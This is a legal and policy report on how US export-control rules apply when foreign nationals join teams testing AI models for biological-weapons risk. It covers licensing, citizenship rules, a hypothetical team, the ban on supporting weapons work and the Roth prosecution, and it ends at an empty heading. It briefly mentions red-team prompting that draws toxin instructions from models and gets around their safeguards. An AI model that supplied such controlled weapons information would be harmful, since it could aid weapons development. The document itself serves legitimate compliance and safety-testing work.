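# Deemed export rules and foreign nationals on teams that test AI for weapons risks

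## What the deemed export rule covers and what a weapons-risk evaluation produces

In United States law, a deemed export is a release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the country. The government treats it as an export to that person's own country. For example, a British citizen might work on a visa at an AI company in San Francisco that is testing whether its newest model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If an American colleague sends over a file of test results that contains controlled information, opening it counts as an export to the United Kingdom. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives almost the same example, with the American in Washington and the British colleague in Palo Alto.

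A weapons-risk evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon. The large American AI companies run these evaluations on new models, partly with their own staff and partly with outsiders. Bloomfield and two fellow lawyers name the firms Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights and the British government's AI Safety Institute among the outsiders. They also point out that many of the world's top biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or EU countries. A company that wants the best experts to judge a model's knowledge of biology will therefore probably have foreign nationals on its team.

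Sharing information with a foreign national can be lawful even when it counts as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for most information of this kind. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), an employer needs a license only if sending the same information to the foreign national's country would require one, and even then a standing exception may apply. Certain biological technologies can go to Britain without a license, so a British evaluator may be able to read a file without one when a colleague of another nationality cannot. Who can read the file depends on what it contains, which agency controls that information, and which country the law assigns to each reader.

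### Two sets of regulations, and which comes first

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and services. Each set of regulations has its own term for the information it covers.

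In the EAR, BIS defines "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, make, install or use an item, or to maintain, repair or refurbish it. It can take any form, including a conversation, a drawing, a formula, a table or something a visitor works out by looking at a machine. The Commerce Control List identifies which technology is sensitive, and for which reasons. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, information that is not technology falls outside the regulations, apart from some rules about foreign boycotts. Knowing that a model answered 71 percent of a set of biology questions correctly is not necessary for producing a pathogen, so a score alone should be safe to share.

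The ITAR term is "technical data". The current definition, in *§ 120.33 Technical data* of the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers information needed to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify a defense article, which is an item on the US Munitions List. It also covers software directly related to a defense article and classified information about one. It excludes scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as well as general descriptions of what a system is for.

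In biology, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR cover proprietary information about producing certain listed pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR cover information about agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes. One long conversation with a model could move from information covered by the EAR to information covered by the ITAR. The ITAR are stricter, because a company needs DDTC's approval for every export of technical data unless one of the few exemptions applies.

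A company first checks whether an item is on the ITAR's Munitions List, because items that the State Department controls exclusively are not subject to the EAR. Under the procedure in eCFR's *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes*, the reviewer starts from the item's general characteristics, finds the likely category on the list, and tries to match the item to a specific entry. If nothing fits, the reviewer moves on to other agencies' controls, including the EAR. The procedure suits hardware better than text, because a reviewer with a transcript has to work out what item the information is about before checking whether that item is on the list.

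The Department of Energy has its own export rules for technology related to producing special nuclear material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has export rules for reactor-related equipment. Anything that either agency controls exclusively is also outside the EAR.

A company that cannot tell which regime applies may ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on whether the Munitions List covers an item. DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and must give a preliminary response within 10 working days. If DDTC has not issued a final ruling after 45 days, the company may ask it to expedite the request. A BIS classification or advisory opinion is no substitute, because BIS provides that neither establishes that an item is subject to the EAR. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations within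 weeks, so a test could easily end before the 45 days do.

### What counts as a release

Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. The ITAR's similar definition covers the same two routes for technical data. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists examples such as handing over documents, training someone, demonstrating equipment, discussing technical details and giving electronic access to files. In an AI company, the equivalents would be a shared screen, a message channel or a results dashboard. The guide also explains that a deemed export requires controlled information to reach a foreign person, so a person's nationality alone does not create one.

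The EAR and the ITAR treat passwords differently. Under the EAR, someone who passes on a password or decryption key needs the same authorization as for the information itself if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that doing so would lead to an unauthorized release. The ITAR, in the copy of part 120 kept by the legislation service Lexaris, requires authorization to give a foreign person any key or password that can open encrypted technical data, whether or not the company knows that a release would follow. An evaluation manager who gives a team that includes foreign nationals the key to an encrypted folder of military technical data could therefore break the ITAR before anyone opens a file. Under either set of rules, access to the encrypted files is not a release if the encryption meets the stated standards.

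The origin of the knowledge makes no difference. If a Canadian scientist on the team writes a test question from her own expertise, there is no release to her, because she learns nothing from her own question. But the EAR apply to all items in the United States, with certain exclusions, so once the question is stored on a server in California, showing it to an Indian colleague may be a deemed export to India. The model's answer could be a release to the Canadian, because she may learn something from it.

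The same principle applies to releases abroad. If an American company sends controlled technology to a contractor in London, the transfer is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. If the contractor then shows the technology to a French employee, the release is a deemed reexport to France, although BIS exempts some releases by employers abroad to their own staff.

### Foreign persons and their countries

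Both agencies distinguish between US persons and foreign persons. BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under a section of immigration law that covers refugees and people with asylum. The ITAR wording, reproduced in govinfo (2024), has the same effect. Someone who has spent ten years in California on temporary work visas is therefore still a foreign person, but becomes a US person on receiving a green card. Passing controlled information to a US person inside the United States is not an export of any kind.

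Organizations are also either US persons or foreign persons. A company incorporated in the United States is a US person even if most of its engineers are not. Foreign governments and all their agencies are foreign persons, including the British institute that helps test American models.

Once an employer knows that someone is a foreign person, it has to work out which country the export goes to, and the two regimes have different rules for this.

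Under the EAR, only a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts. BIS's guidance page, *Deemed exports*, explains that for people with more than one status, this is as a general policy the one they obtained last. An Indian citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada in 2020 and then took a job in California on a visa counts as Canadian. If the status is uncertain, for instance because there are signs of involvement with a missile or nuclear program, the employer should ask BIS. The bureau then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely connected to.

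The ITAR counts every citizenship a person holds or has held, but only current permanent residency. Section 120.50 deems the release an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". A 2022 client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) gives the example of a citizen of Haiti who later becomes a citizen of Canada. The EAR treats that person as Canadian, while the ITAR treats them as both Canadian and Haitian.

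The firm wrote the alert because the State Department had proposed dropping past citizenships from the test, so that a renounced nationality would no longer count. The firm welcomed the idea, partly because companies that ask staff about former nationalities can breach discrimination law in Australia, Canada and the European Union. Three years later, the regulation still did not include the change. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, which that site last checked for updates in May 2025, still contains the words "has held", and so does the copy at Lexaris.

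A copy of the passport someone showed on their first day at work is therefore not enough for either regime. It may not show the latest status the person obtained, which BIS needs, and it doesn't show the earlier ones, which DDTC also counts.

### Source code, and information outside the rules

The EAR's deemed export rule covers technology and source code, but not object code. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and object code is the executable form that a computer runs. In a cyber evaluation, a Canadian tester can run a compiled tool on a company machine in San Francisco without a deemed export, but reading the tool's controlled source code would be one. Sending the compiled program to Toronto is an actual export. Encryption code has a separate definition of export, which counts a transfer inside the United States only if it goes to an embassy or affiliate of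 a foreign country. The ITAR make no distinction between source and object code, so software directly related to a defense article is technical data in either form.

Some information is free of these controls because it is already public, or soon will be. The main exclusions have slightly different names and limits:

- Published information, in the EAR, is unclassified technology or software that is available to the public with no restriction on passing it further.
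- Public domain information, in the ITAR, is published information that the public can generally get at through listed channels such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences.
- Fundamental research, in the EAR, is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily for open publication, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.
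- The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research is similar but covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so an AI company cannot use it for research in its own offices.

Bloomfield and colleagues think a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally won't qualify for the exclusions. It is harder to say how far the exclusions protect a test built from public sources, or a model's answer to that test.

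### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation generates a lot of material before it produces a score. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe the biological tests, evaluators write short-answer questions, set the model long tasks with several steps, hold extended conversations with it, and give it harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. They record what the model revealed and how easily a determined user could get around its safeguards. If the results are bad, another group designs better safeguards, and that group needs to see at least some of what went wrong.

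In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both agencies for guidance on AI evaluations, so the markings below are this report's own application of the definitions to each kind of material, not official rulings.

| Product | Could it carry controlled information? |
|---|---|
| Questions and task instructions | Sometimes. A short question may only name a problem, while a detailed task may contain part of the solution. |
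| Reference answers and grading guides | Yes. They hold the correct answer, often in an expert's own words. |
| Model transcripts | Yes, and nobody can be sure before reading them. |
| Expert grades | A bare grade, no. Written comments, yes. |
| Test software and tools | Sometimes, mostly in cyber evaluations, where source code and object code differ. |
| Reports | Summary scores, no. Excerpts and technical appendices, yes. |
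| Safeguard designs | Policies and thresholds, rarely. Example conversations for training a filter, yes. |

"Yes" here means that the material could contain controlled information, not that it usually does. Many transcripts will contain none because the model refused to answer, got the answer wrong, or repeated a textbook. Even detailed information is unlikely to need a license for nationals of most countries if the organism or machine it describes is not on a control list.

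Expert comments need more care than they might seem to, because a grader who explains why an answer is wrong may supply the information the model lacked. Even if the model's text and the grader's correction are each fairly harmless, together they may amount to a working explanation.

A company can review its questions and reference answers before a test begins and keep the sensitive ones from certain staff. It cannot screen transcripts this way, because the model's answers don't exist yet. If a foreign national runs the test, they will be the first to see those answers, which the company may not be allowed to show them. Having a US person read the answers first solves the legal problem, but it may spoil the test if the foreign national is on the team because nobody else can judge the answers.

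Reports are easier to handle because a writer can split one into a summary that everybody reads and an annex with restricted access. But a safeguard team often needs more than the summary, since people who build a filter to catch dangerous answers need examples of them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore warn that the transfers can continue after testing ends, when a company starts fixing the problems.

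### How many people this affects

Good figures are scarce. The most recent large count of top AI researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, from September 2026. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2 percent of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2025, down from 46.4 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. These shares are based on where researchers work, so a Chinese citizen at a San Francisco company counts toward the American total, and the figures don't show how many researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. They do suggest that American employers have a smaller share of top researchers to draw on than in 2022, and so less room to turn any of them away.

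Other studies count researchers by birthplace or by the country of their first degree. Those shares are more relevant but too high, because they include people who have since become citizens or permanent residents. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 60 of them born abroad. If 20 of the 60 have become US citizens and another 15 hold green cards, the laboratory has 25 foreign persons. The foreign-born share, 60 percent, is more than double the share that the deemed export rule covers. At most 25 people might need a license for a given file, and the number could be lower because the requirement under the EAR depends on the country and the information.

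The national share hardly matters for a particular evaluation, because weapons-risk teams are small and the deemed export question arises if even one foreign person needs to read one controlled transcript.

### A team of five

A made-up team of five shows how the definitions classify people. All five work in the same San Francisco office and would normally read the transcripts. The table lists every citizenship and foreign permanent residency they have held.

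| Team member | Status in law | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born green-card holder, still a Chinese citizen | US person | None | None |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | Foreign person | Canada | Canada |
| British citizen on a work visa who also holds Iranian citizenship | Foreign person | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and Iran |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | Foreign person | India | India |
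| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Foreign person | China | China |

Two of the five are Chinese citizens, one with a green card and one on a work visa. The company can show the green-card holder any file on the project without making an export to China, at least under these two sets of regulations. Showing a controlled file to the colleague on a work visa is an export to China. If that colleague gets a green card midway through the project, the same sharing is no longer an export, and the company no longer needs any license it had obtained for it. But a permanent resident who flies to Shanghai with controlled transcripts on a laptop has made an actual export, as a US citizen would.

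The British and Iranian member is the hardest to classify. The table is based on Iranian citizenship from birth and British citizenship acquired as an adult, so BIS counts the United Kingdom. If the order were reversed, BIS would count Iran. If the person had held both citizenships from birth, neither would be the "last" one, and the company would be wise to ask BIS for its view. The order doesn't matter under the ITAR because DDTC counts both countries, and it would still count Iran if this person gave up Iranian citizenship.

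## A biology evaluation with foreign evaluators under the Commerce rules

Suppose the San Francisco company with the team of five wants to test how far its nearly finished model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues give three examples of work on such a test that could involve an export. A Canadian researcher at an AI company writes prompts to get a model to give instructions for making a toxin. An American contractor shares test protocols with a British employee of an AI company. An academic from an EU country, working at an American university, studies reports on what a model could do. The protocols in the second example concern a weaponized agent, so the State Department's stricter rules may apply to them, but the Commerce Department's rules could cover the other two examples.

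For each file, the company has to work out whether the EAR control the information, which control number covers it, whether this reader needs a license, and whether a license exception applies.

### Finding the control number

Every entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Three of them cover biological agents: 1C351 for pathogens and toxins that affect people or animals, 1C353 for genetic elements and genetically modified organisms, and 1C354 for plant pathogens. These three cover physical material, so a transcript can't fall under them. Information has separate ECCNs. ECCN 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing the listed agents, and 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. In a weapons-risk evaluation, 1E001 is usually the relevant one.

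Under the EAR, a file that mentions a listed pathogen is 1E001 technology only if it contains information "required" for the listed item, which means the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the characteristics that put the item on the list. An account of an outbreak, a description of symptoms or a treatment guideline doesn't meet that test, but a company's unpublished method for producing a listed agent almost certainly does. Much information falls between these examples. The definition suits machinery, where an engineer can look for the part of a blueprint that gives a machine its restricted performance, but the equivalent for an organism is much less clear.

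Using a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one is safer, and it also has a legal advantage, because information about an unlisted organism is mostly outside 1E001. But required technology stays controlled even if it is also useful for other products, so a method specific to a listed agent remains controlled even if a model describes it using a harmless organism.

The same rules apply to text written by a model. Writers in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, point out that the EAR definition of technology covers information "regardless of whether it was created by AI or humans". The exclusion for published information still applies.

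A long test can also involve export control entries that don't cover the biological agent itself. BIS has separate entries for equipment that people can use to produce biological agents, for technology about that equipment, and for software that designs genetic elements for DNA synthesis machines. If a task has the model plan a laboratory or operate design software, the company has to check those entries as well.

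A company that is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*, the bureau answered 3,700 such requests that year and took 201 days on average. That is too long to wait for a ruling on a transcript before releasing a model, so in practice companies classify their own material. To do this, they have to keep up with changes to the list. BIS added four marine toxins in fiscal 2023, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) renumbered several toxins that December, so an older compliance memo may point to the wrong entries.

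### Which members of the team need a license

Once the company has a control number, it looks up the license requirement for each reader's country. For biological information, the requirements are in section 742.2 of the EAR, which is part of BIS's *Control Policy*. There are two columns that matter:

- Under CB Column 1 ("CB" is for chemical and biological), a license is necessary for every country, expressly including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. This column covers two toxins, their genetic elements, and technology for producing or disposing of the toxins.
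- Under CB Column 2, a license is necessary for every country except members of the Australia Group, the governments that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. This column covers the other agents in the three biological entries, and technology for producing or disposing of them.

Evaluators from allied countries often need no license because this kind of information is now mostly in Column 2. Until December 8, 2023, BIS had all these agents and the related technology in Column 1, so a Canadian or British evaluator would have needed a license for almost any controlled file about a pathogen. BIS moved nearly everything to Column 2 in *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). It reasoned that all members of the group, which then numbered 43 including the United States, have effective export controls of their own, and noted that in 2021 it had approved about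 1,000 applications to send these items to member countries and denied none. The two toxins stayed in Column 1 because of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

India's status is easy to get wrong because the country joined the Australia Group late, on January 19, 2018, as BIS noted in a rule that year. BIS then removed the Column 2 license requirement for India and added it to Country Group A:3, the list of Australia Group members, according to Edward Goetz of the law firm Crowell & Moring. BIS's current table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still lists India in Group A and in none of the Group D categories, which BIS uses for countries that raise particular security concerns. The table lists China in Group D and not in Group A.

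For the team of five, the requirements come out as follows.

| Team member | Country under the EAR | Production information on an unlisted organism | Production information on most listed agents | Production information on the two toxins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | No license | No license | No license |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | Canada | No license | No license | License |
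| British citizen on a work visa, also Iranian | United Kingdom | No license | No license | License |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | No license | No license | License |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | No license | License | License |

The company therefore needs one license for a typical controlled transcript about a listed pathogen, to cover the Chinese citizen on a work visa. It needs four for a transcript about either of the two toxins. The Canadian researcher in Bloomfield and colleagues' example belongs in the last column, because the toxin they chose is one of the two. The European academic in their other example can read most reports without a Commerce license, because every EU country belongs to the Australia Group.

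If the team member with British and Iranian citizenship had acquired the Iranian citizenship more recently, the company would have to comply with the embargo on Iran as well as the biological controls.

The Australia Group includes India, Mexico and Türkiye but not Israel, Singapore or Taiwan, so its membership doesn't follow the usual alliances. An Israeli biologist in San Francisco would therefore need a license for a file that an Indian colleague could read without one. Bloomfield and colleagues think the Column 2 rule may be enough for companies whose foreign evaluators come mostly from member countries. That seems right for Commerce-controlled information, provided the test leaves out the two toxins and the company knows each evaluator's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

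Even nationals of Australia Group countries face limits. A Canadian who received a file without a license can't pass it on to a Chinese colleague who needs one. If the information is military technical data, the company has to deal with the State Department for the Canadian too. Under section 744.4, BIS also requires a license to export any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one, to any country if the exporter knows it will be used to make a biological weapon. A company that tests in good faith has no such knowledge about its staff, but if it learned something alarming about one of them, that person's Australia Group nationality would no longer help.

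### When an exception helps

A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license. Bloomfield and colleagues single out GOV, the exception for exports that involve governments. They describe it as a way to share technology, for official rather than commercial use, with a foreign ministry or agency that works with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefense.

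eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* has several separate routes. One covers items for the official use of an agency of a "cooperating government", a term that includes the governments in another BIS country group, A:1, plus Singapore and Taiwan. This route could matter when a company wants to share results with a foreign government's AI testing institute. A British agency rarely needs it, because most biological technology can go to Britain without a license, but an agency in Singapore might need it because Singapore is outside the Australia Group. Some items are ineligible, so the company would still have to check the item's control number against the exclusions.

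None of this helps the team of five, because they work for a private company. A Chinese or British evaluator on its payroll isn't an agency of a cooperating government.

GOV also authorizes a company to transfer technology in furtherance of a contract with a US agency if the contract provides for the transfer and the technology isn't for developing or producing certain military items. A company that runs its biology test under such a contract could perhaps use this for its foreign staff, though it would be sensible to get that confirmed in writing. Joint testing with a foreign government can't rely on GOV's provision for cooperative programs if it involves anything under chemical or biological controls, which BIS has excluded from that provision. A company also can't send files through a federal agency just to use the agency's own permission, because the exception doesn't apply when the agency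 is only a go-between for a private party.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that most cases outside the "no license required" rule will need BIS's approval, particularly those that involve people from non-member countries.

### What the company sends to BIS

To show the Chinese evaluator a controlled transcript about a listed pathogen, the company applies for a deemed export license through BIS's online system. Under BIS's September 2024 guidelines, each application can cover only one foreign person, and BIS returns any that name more. The company would have to send four applications for the file about one of the two toxins.

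An application has four main parts. The company uploads copies of the person's current passport, visa and work authorization. It writes a letter of explanation that identifies the person, gives the exact address where the release will happen, lists the technology's control number, and describes what the person will do with the technology. It also attaches the person's resume and its technology control plan, which sets out the measures that keep the information from other foreign persons not authorized to see it.

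BIS asks for a resume that lists the person's place of birth, every citizenship and foreign permanent residency, each degree with dates and addresses, each job with the skills acquired, all research and publications, and any military service. The company has to explain any gaps. The British team member's Iranian citizenship doesn't affect whether a license is necessary, but it would appear in an application to see a file about the two toxins, and reviewers would presumably take an interest in it. There is also an optional space for special considerations, such as rare technical skills, where an AI company could explain why it needs this particular biologist.

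BIS asks for a detailed account of the end use and gives "for research purposes" as an example of an inadequate answer. The form also requires a dollar value for the technology, although BIS accepts a nominal one dollar. In the 2023 rule, BIS estimated the paperwork at 29.4 minutes per submission, which can hardly include the time needed to write the letter and the control plan.

The technical scope is the part of the letter that fits an AI evaluation worst, because the company has to define and limit the technology that the person will receive. A manufacturer can do this because it knows what is in its drawings, but an evaluator needs permission to read answers that a model has not written yet. The company's best option is probably to describe a category, such as 1E001 production technology for stated groups of agents as it may appear in test materials and model outputs, and to have someone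 else check each transcript against it. If the scope is too narrow, an unexpected answer will fall outside the license, but if it is very broad, the company is asking BIS to clear a foreign national for almost any information about producing dangerous agents.

BIS can send the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If they disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The clock stops in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. Disputes are uncommon, and in fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee took up 614 cases, under 2 percent of the number of applications BIS processed.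 Of those cases, 45 went to the senior committee.

BIS's general policy is to approve a deemed export if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. Under section 742.2, BIS also denies a license for biological technology if the release would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. In deciding this, it considers the end use, the risk of diversion, the reliability of the people involved, any assurances they give, and the home country's weapons capabilities and export controls. BIS also reviews an application for a Chinese citizen under a separate licensing policy for China. An evaluator can argue that the purpose of the work is to prevent weapons, which should count for a lot when BIS considers the end use. But the information is almost bound to be sensitive, because the team is looking for the model's most dangerous answers.

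An approved license normally comes with three conditions. The company must report each year whether the person's job or immigration status has changed, and it must set up procedures to enforce the license's limits. The person must certify in writing that they understand the terms and will not pass the technology on without any permission the EAR require. BIS also makes the approval valid only while the person has a valid visa and work authorization. It warns that companies often report "no change" when the documents on file have expired, which can lead to a violation.

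A BIS license generally lasts four years, unless the visa or work permission runs out sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues emphasize that BIS can issue multiyear authorizations that cover repeated transfers to a named person, so the company doesn't need a new license for each disclosure. One well-scoped license for the Chinese evaluator could cover hundreds of transcripts from this model and the next few. BIS ends the yearly reporting if the person gets a green card.

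### How long BIS takes

There is no up-to-date public figure for deemed exports alone. The BIS statistics page has a separate series for them covering 2018 to 2022, but the totals in the bureau's later annual reports combine them with ordinary exports. In June, Representative Gregory Meeks (2026) submitted an amendment that would require the bureau to report average and median processing times separately for deemed exports. Until such a requirement becomes law, the figures for all licenses are the nearest guide.

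In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists about 30,500 applications and an average time of 62 days for calendar 2025.

People disagree about what caused the delay. BIS blames part of it on the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, and stresses that 62 days is well under the law's 90-day benchmark. In a July letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, that applications had piled up, and that BIS was reportedly holding some indefinitely. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also links the slower pace to staff turnover and the shutdown. But by BIS's own count, the average had already risen from 38 to 60 days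 by 2024, so most of the increase came before both.

The average probably understates the current problem because it covers only applications that BIS has finished with. An application that has been pending for eight months doesn't count until BIS decides it. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that only 30 percent of businesses surveyed thought BIS follows its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies.

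The wait also depends on the country and the technology. David Shepardson of Reuters reported testimony by the head of BIS that applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, when the average for all countries was about 40, and that the government approved 69.9 percent of the China applications. Applications involving allied countries can also be slow. According to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), members of a semiconductor trade group waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The firms in the CSIS survey reported much longer times than BIS's 38-day average for 2023, but CSIS cautions that its sample leans toward chip exports. Nobody has shown that applications for biologists move at the same pace as applications for chips. They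 may be quicker, because they involve less money and trade politics, or slower, because more agencies want to review them.

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that a license can take "a month or more", which is long for an evaluation that lasts weeks. The 2025 average was closer to two months. For example, a company might give testers a model on March 1 and plan to release it on March 29. If the company applies for the Chinese evaluator's license on March 1 and BIS takes the average time, the answer will arrive on May 2, about five weeks after the release.

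A company can avoid delaying each test by applying for a license when the person joins rather than when the model is ready. The license covers a person and a type of technology, not a particular model, so the company waits once for each hire and can then test several models. This works for permanent staff from countries outside the Australia Group, but it works badly for an outside specialist whom the company calls in because a model has just done something unexpected. It also doesn't help if the model's unexpected answer goes beyond what the license covers.

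A company under time pressure could delay the release, leave the foreign evaluator out, or share the file anyway and risk a penalty. Sharing the file has become riskier. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The landmark cases it highlights involved chip-making and chip-design products, not deemed exports in biology, but that probably won't reassure an AI company's lawyers much.

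OpenAI has asked for a general authorization that would replace individual licenses. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to make testing easier, for example by committing to response times for evaluation licenses, but they want to keep the controls. They argue that if a released model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company that built or deployed the model could be responsible for an export. A company that takes this risk seriously has a strong reason to test its model for such information before releasing it.

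### The ban on supporting biological weapons work

A separate rule, section 744.6, restricts what U.S. persons may do, whether or not anything crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. Under the current version, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, they may not "support" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license from BIS. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" that work.

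Section 744.6 uses "US person" more broadly than the deemed export rule does, because BIS also counts anyone physically in the United States. The green-card holder on the team of five can read every file without a deemed export license but still has to comply with this ban. The other four also have to comply while they are in San Francisco.

The wording used to be narrower. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the ban covered work that a person knew "will directly assist" in making or using such weapons. BIS replaced that phrase in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) because Congress, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, had authorized controls on activities that "may support" weapons programs. As a result, the help no longer has to be direct or certain. In the same rule, BIS made clear that the ban applies even if the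 items involved are not subject to the EAR.

Evaluators understandably find this uncomfortable. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American on a safety team who gets a model to describe steps toward modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. The tester's job was to get that answer, but it might help somebody who wanted a weapon. A nervous reader could conclude that the tester has knowingly performed a service that "may assist" in the "design" of a biological weapon, and violations can lead to prison.

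The weapons part of section 744.6 lacks some protections that an evaluator might hope for. BIS expressly excluded published information and fundamental research from the parts about advanced chips, but not from the weapons part. No license exceptions apply to the weapons part. BIS can notify a person individually that an activity needs a license, but people must comply even if they haven't been notified.

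Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless think that good-faith testing falls outside the ban. They argue that creating or testing an AI system in order to evaluate it is fundamentally different from developing a biological weapon, and that work to prevent misuse should not count as assisting or benefiting weapons production. The text gives them some support. It prohibits supporting the design, development or production of a weapon "in or by any country or destination", which suggests that someone must be trying to make one, and in an ordinary evaluation nobody is. The ban also applies only if the tester knows that the work may assist such an effort, which would be a stretch to say of someone whose results go to a team that builds safeguards.

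The argument is weaker if "design" includes a design on paper that nobody intends to build, because the transcript itself could then count as one, whatever the tester's purpose. It is also weaker for a company that handles its results carelessly. A team that keeps dangerous transcripts on a restricted server can truthfully say it knows of no weapons effort that could benefit from them, which would be harder to say if it published them in full.

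BIS could plausibly apply these rules to AI. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, have argued that the long-standing "catch-all" controls, which apply to any item or activity connected with weapons, already make it difficult for people to use American language models to help others develop weapons. The researchers are concerned with people who misuse models rather than people who test them, but the controls they mean include the ones that worry testers. The two groups differ mainly in what they know and intend.

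Bloomfield and colleagues' view is persuasive as a reading of the rule's purpose, and a prosecution of a good-faith evaluator would be very strange. They acknowledge, however, that without explicit guidance from BIS the uncertainty could deter researchers from legitimate work. Applying for a license would not help much, because the company would have to present its safety test as support for a biological weapon, and BIS must deny any application for support that would make a material contribution to one. Evaluators need BIS to state in writing that they don't require a license, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask the bureau to do so.

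## Military technical data and foreign staff: the Roth and Precision Castparts cases

If a model's answer concerns an agent altered for military use, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) may apply instead of BIS's rules, and they restrict foreign evaluators much more. Two enforcement cases, neither about AI, show how the ITAR work when foreign nationals are on a team. In the Roth case, a professor went to prison after sharing data from an Air Force project with his students and taking some of it to China. In the Precision Castparts case, the aerospace company agreed to pay $3 million because a subsidiary had not checked which of its workers were foreign persons.

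### John Roth and the Air Force drones

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. He also owned a minority stake in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company that won an Air Force contract in May 2004 to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (6th Cir. 2011), Roth worked on the project as a consultant and knew from the type of funding that export controls would apply. For the second phase, he signed a subcontract that acknowledged the controls. The contract also incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project.

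Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants for that phase, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who helped run the company, objected to Dai, so they divided the work. Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company, and Dai would work at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with a test rig the project had developed to gather data. An Iranian graduate student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the rig several times.

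When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with Nourgostar. Sherman resisted again, and the dispute reached Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was already in the public domain. Witherspoon told Roth that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on a lecture trip to China.

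Roth flew to China on May 16, 2006, with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop. The laptop held a related proposal to the Defense Department's advanced research agency. The proposal contained controlled information from Boeing, and all but one of its pages carried an export control marking. Nobody opened the files on the flash drive or the laptop during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

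In September 2008, a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts, including 15 for unlicensed exports, one for conspiracy and one for wire fraud. The trial court sentenced him to four years in prison.

### What the appeals court decided

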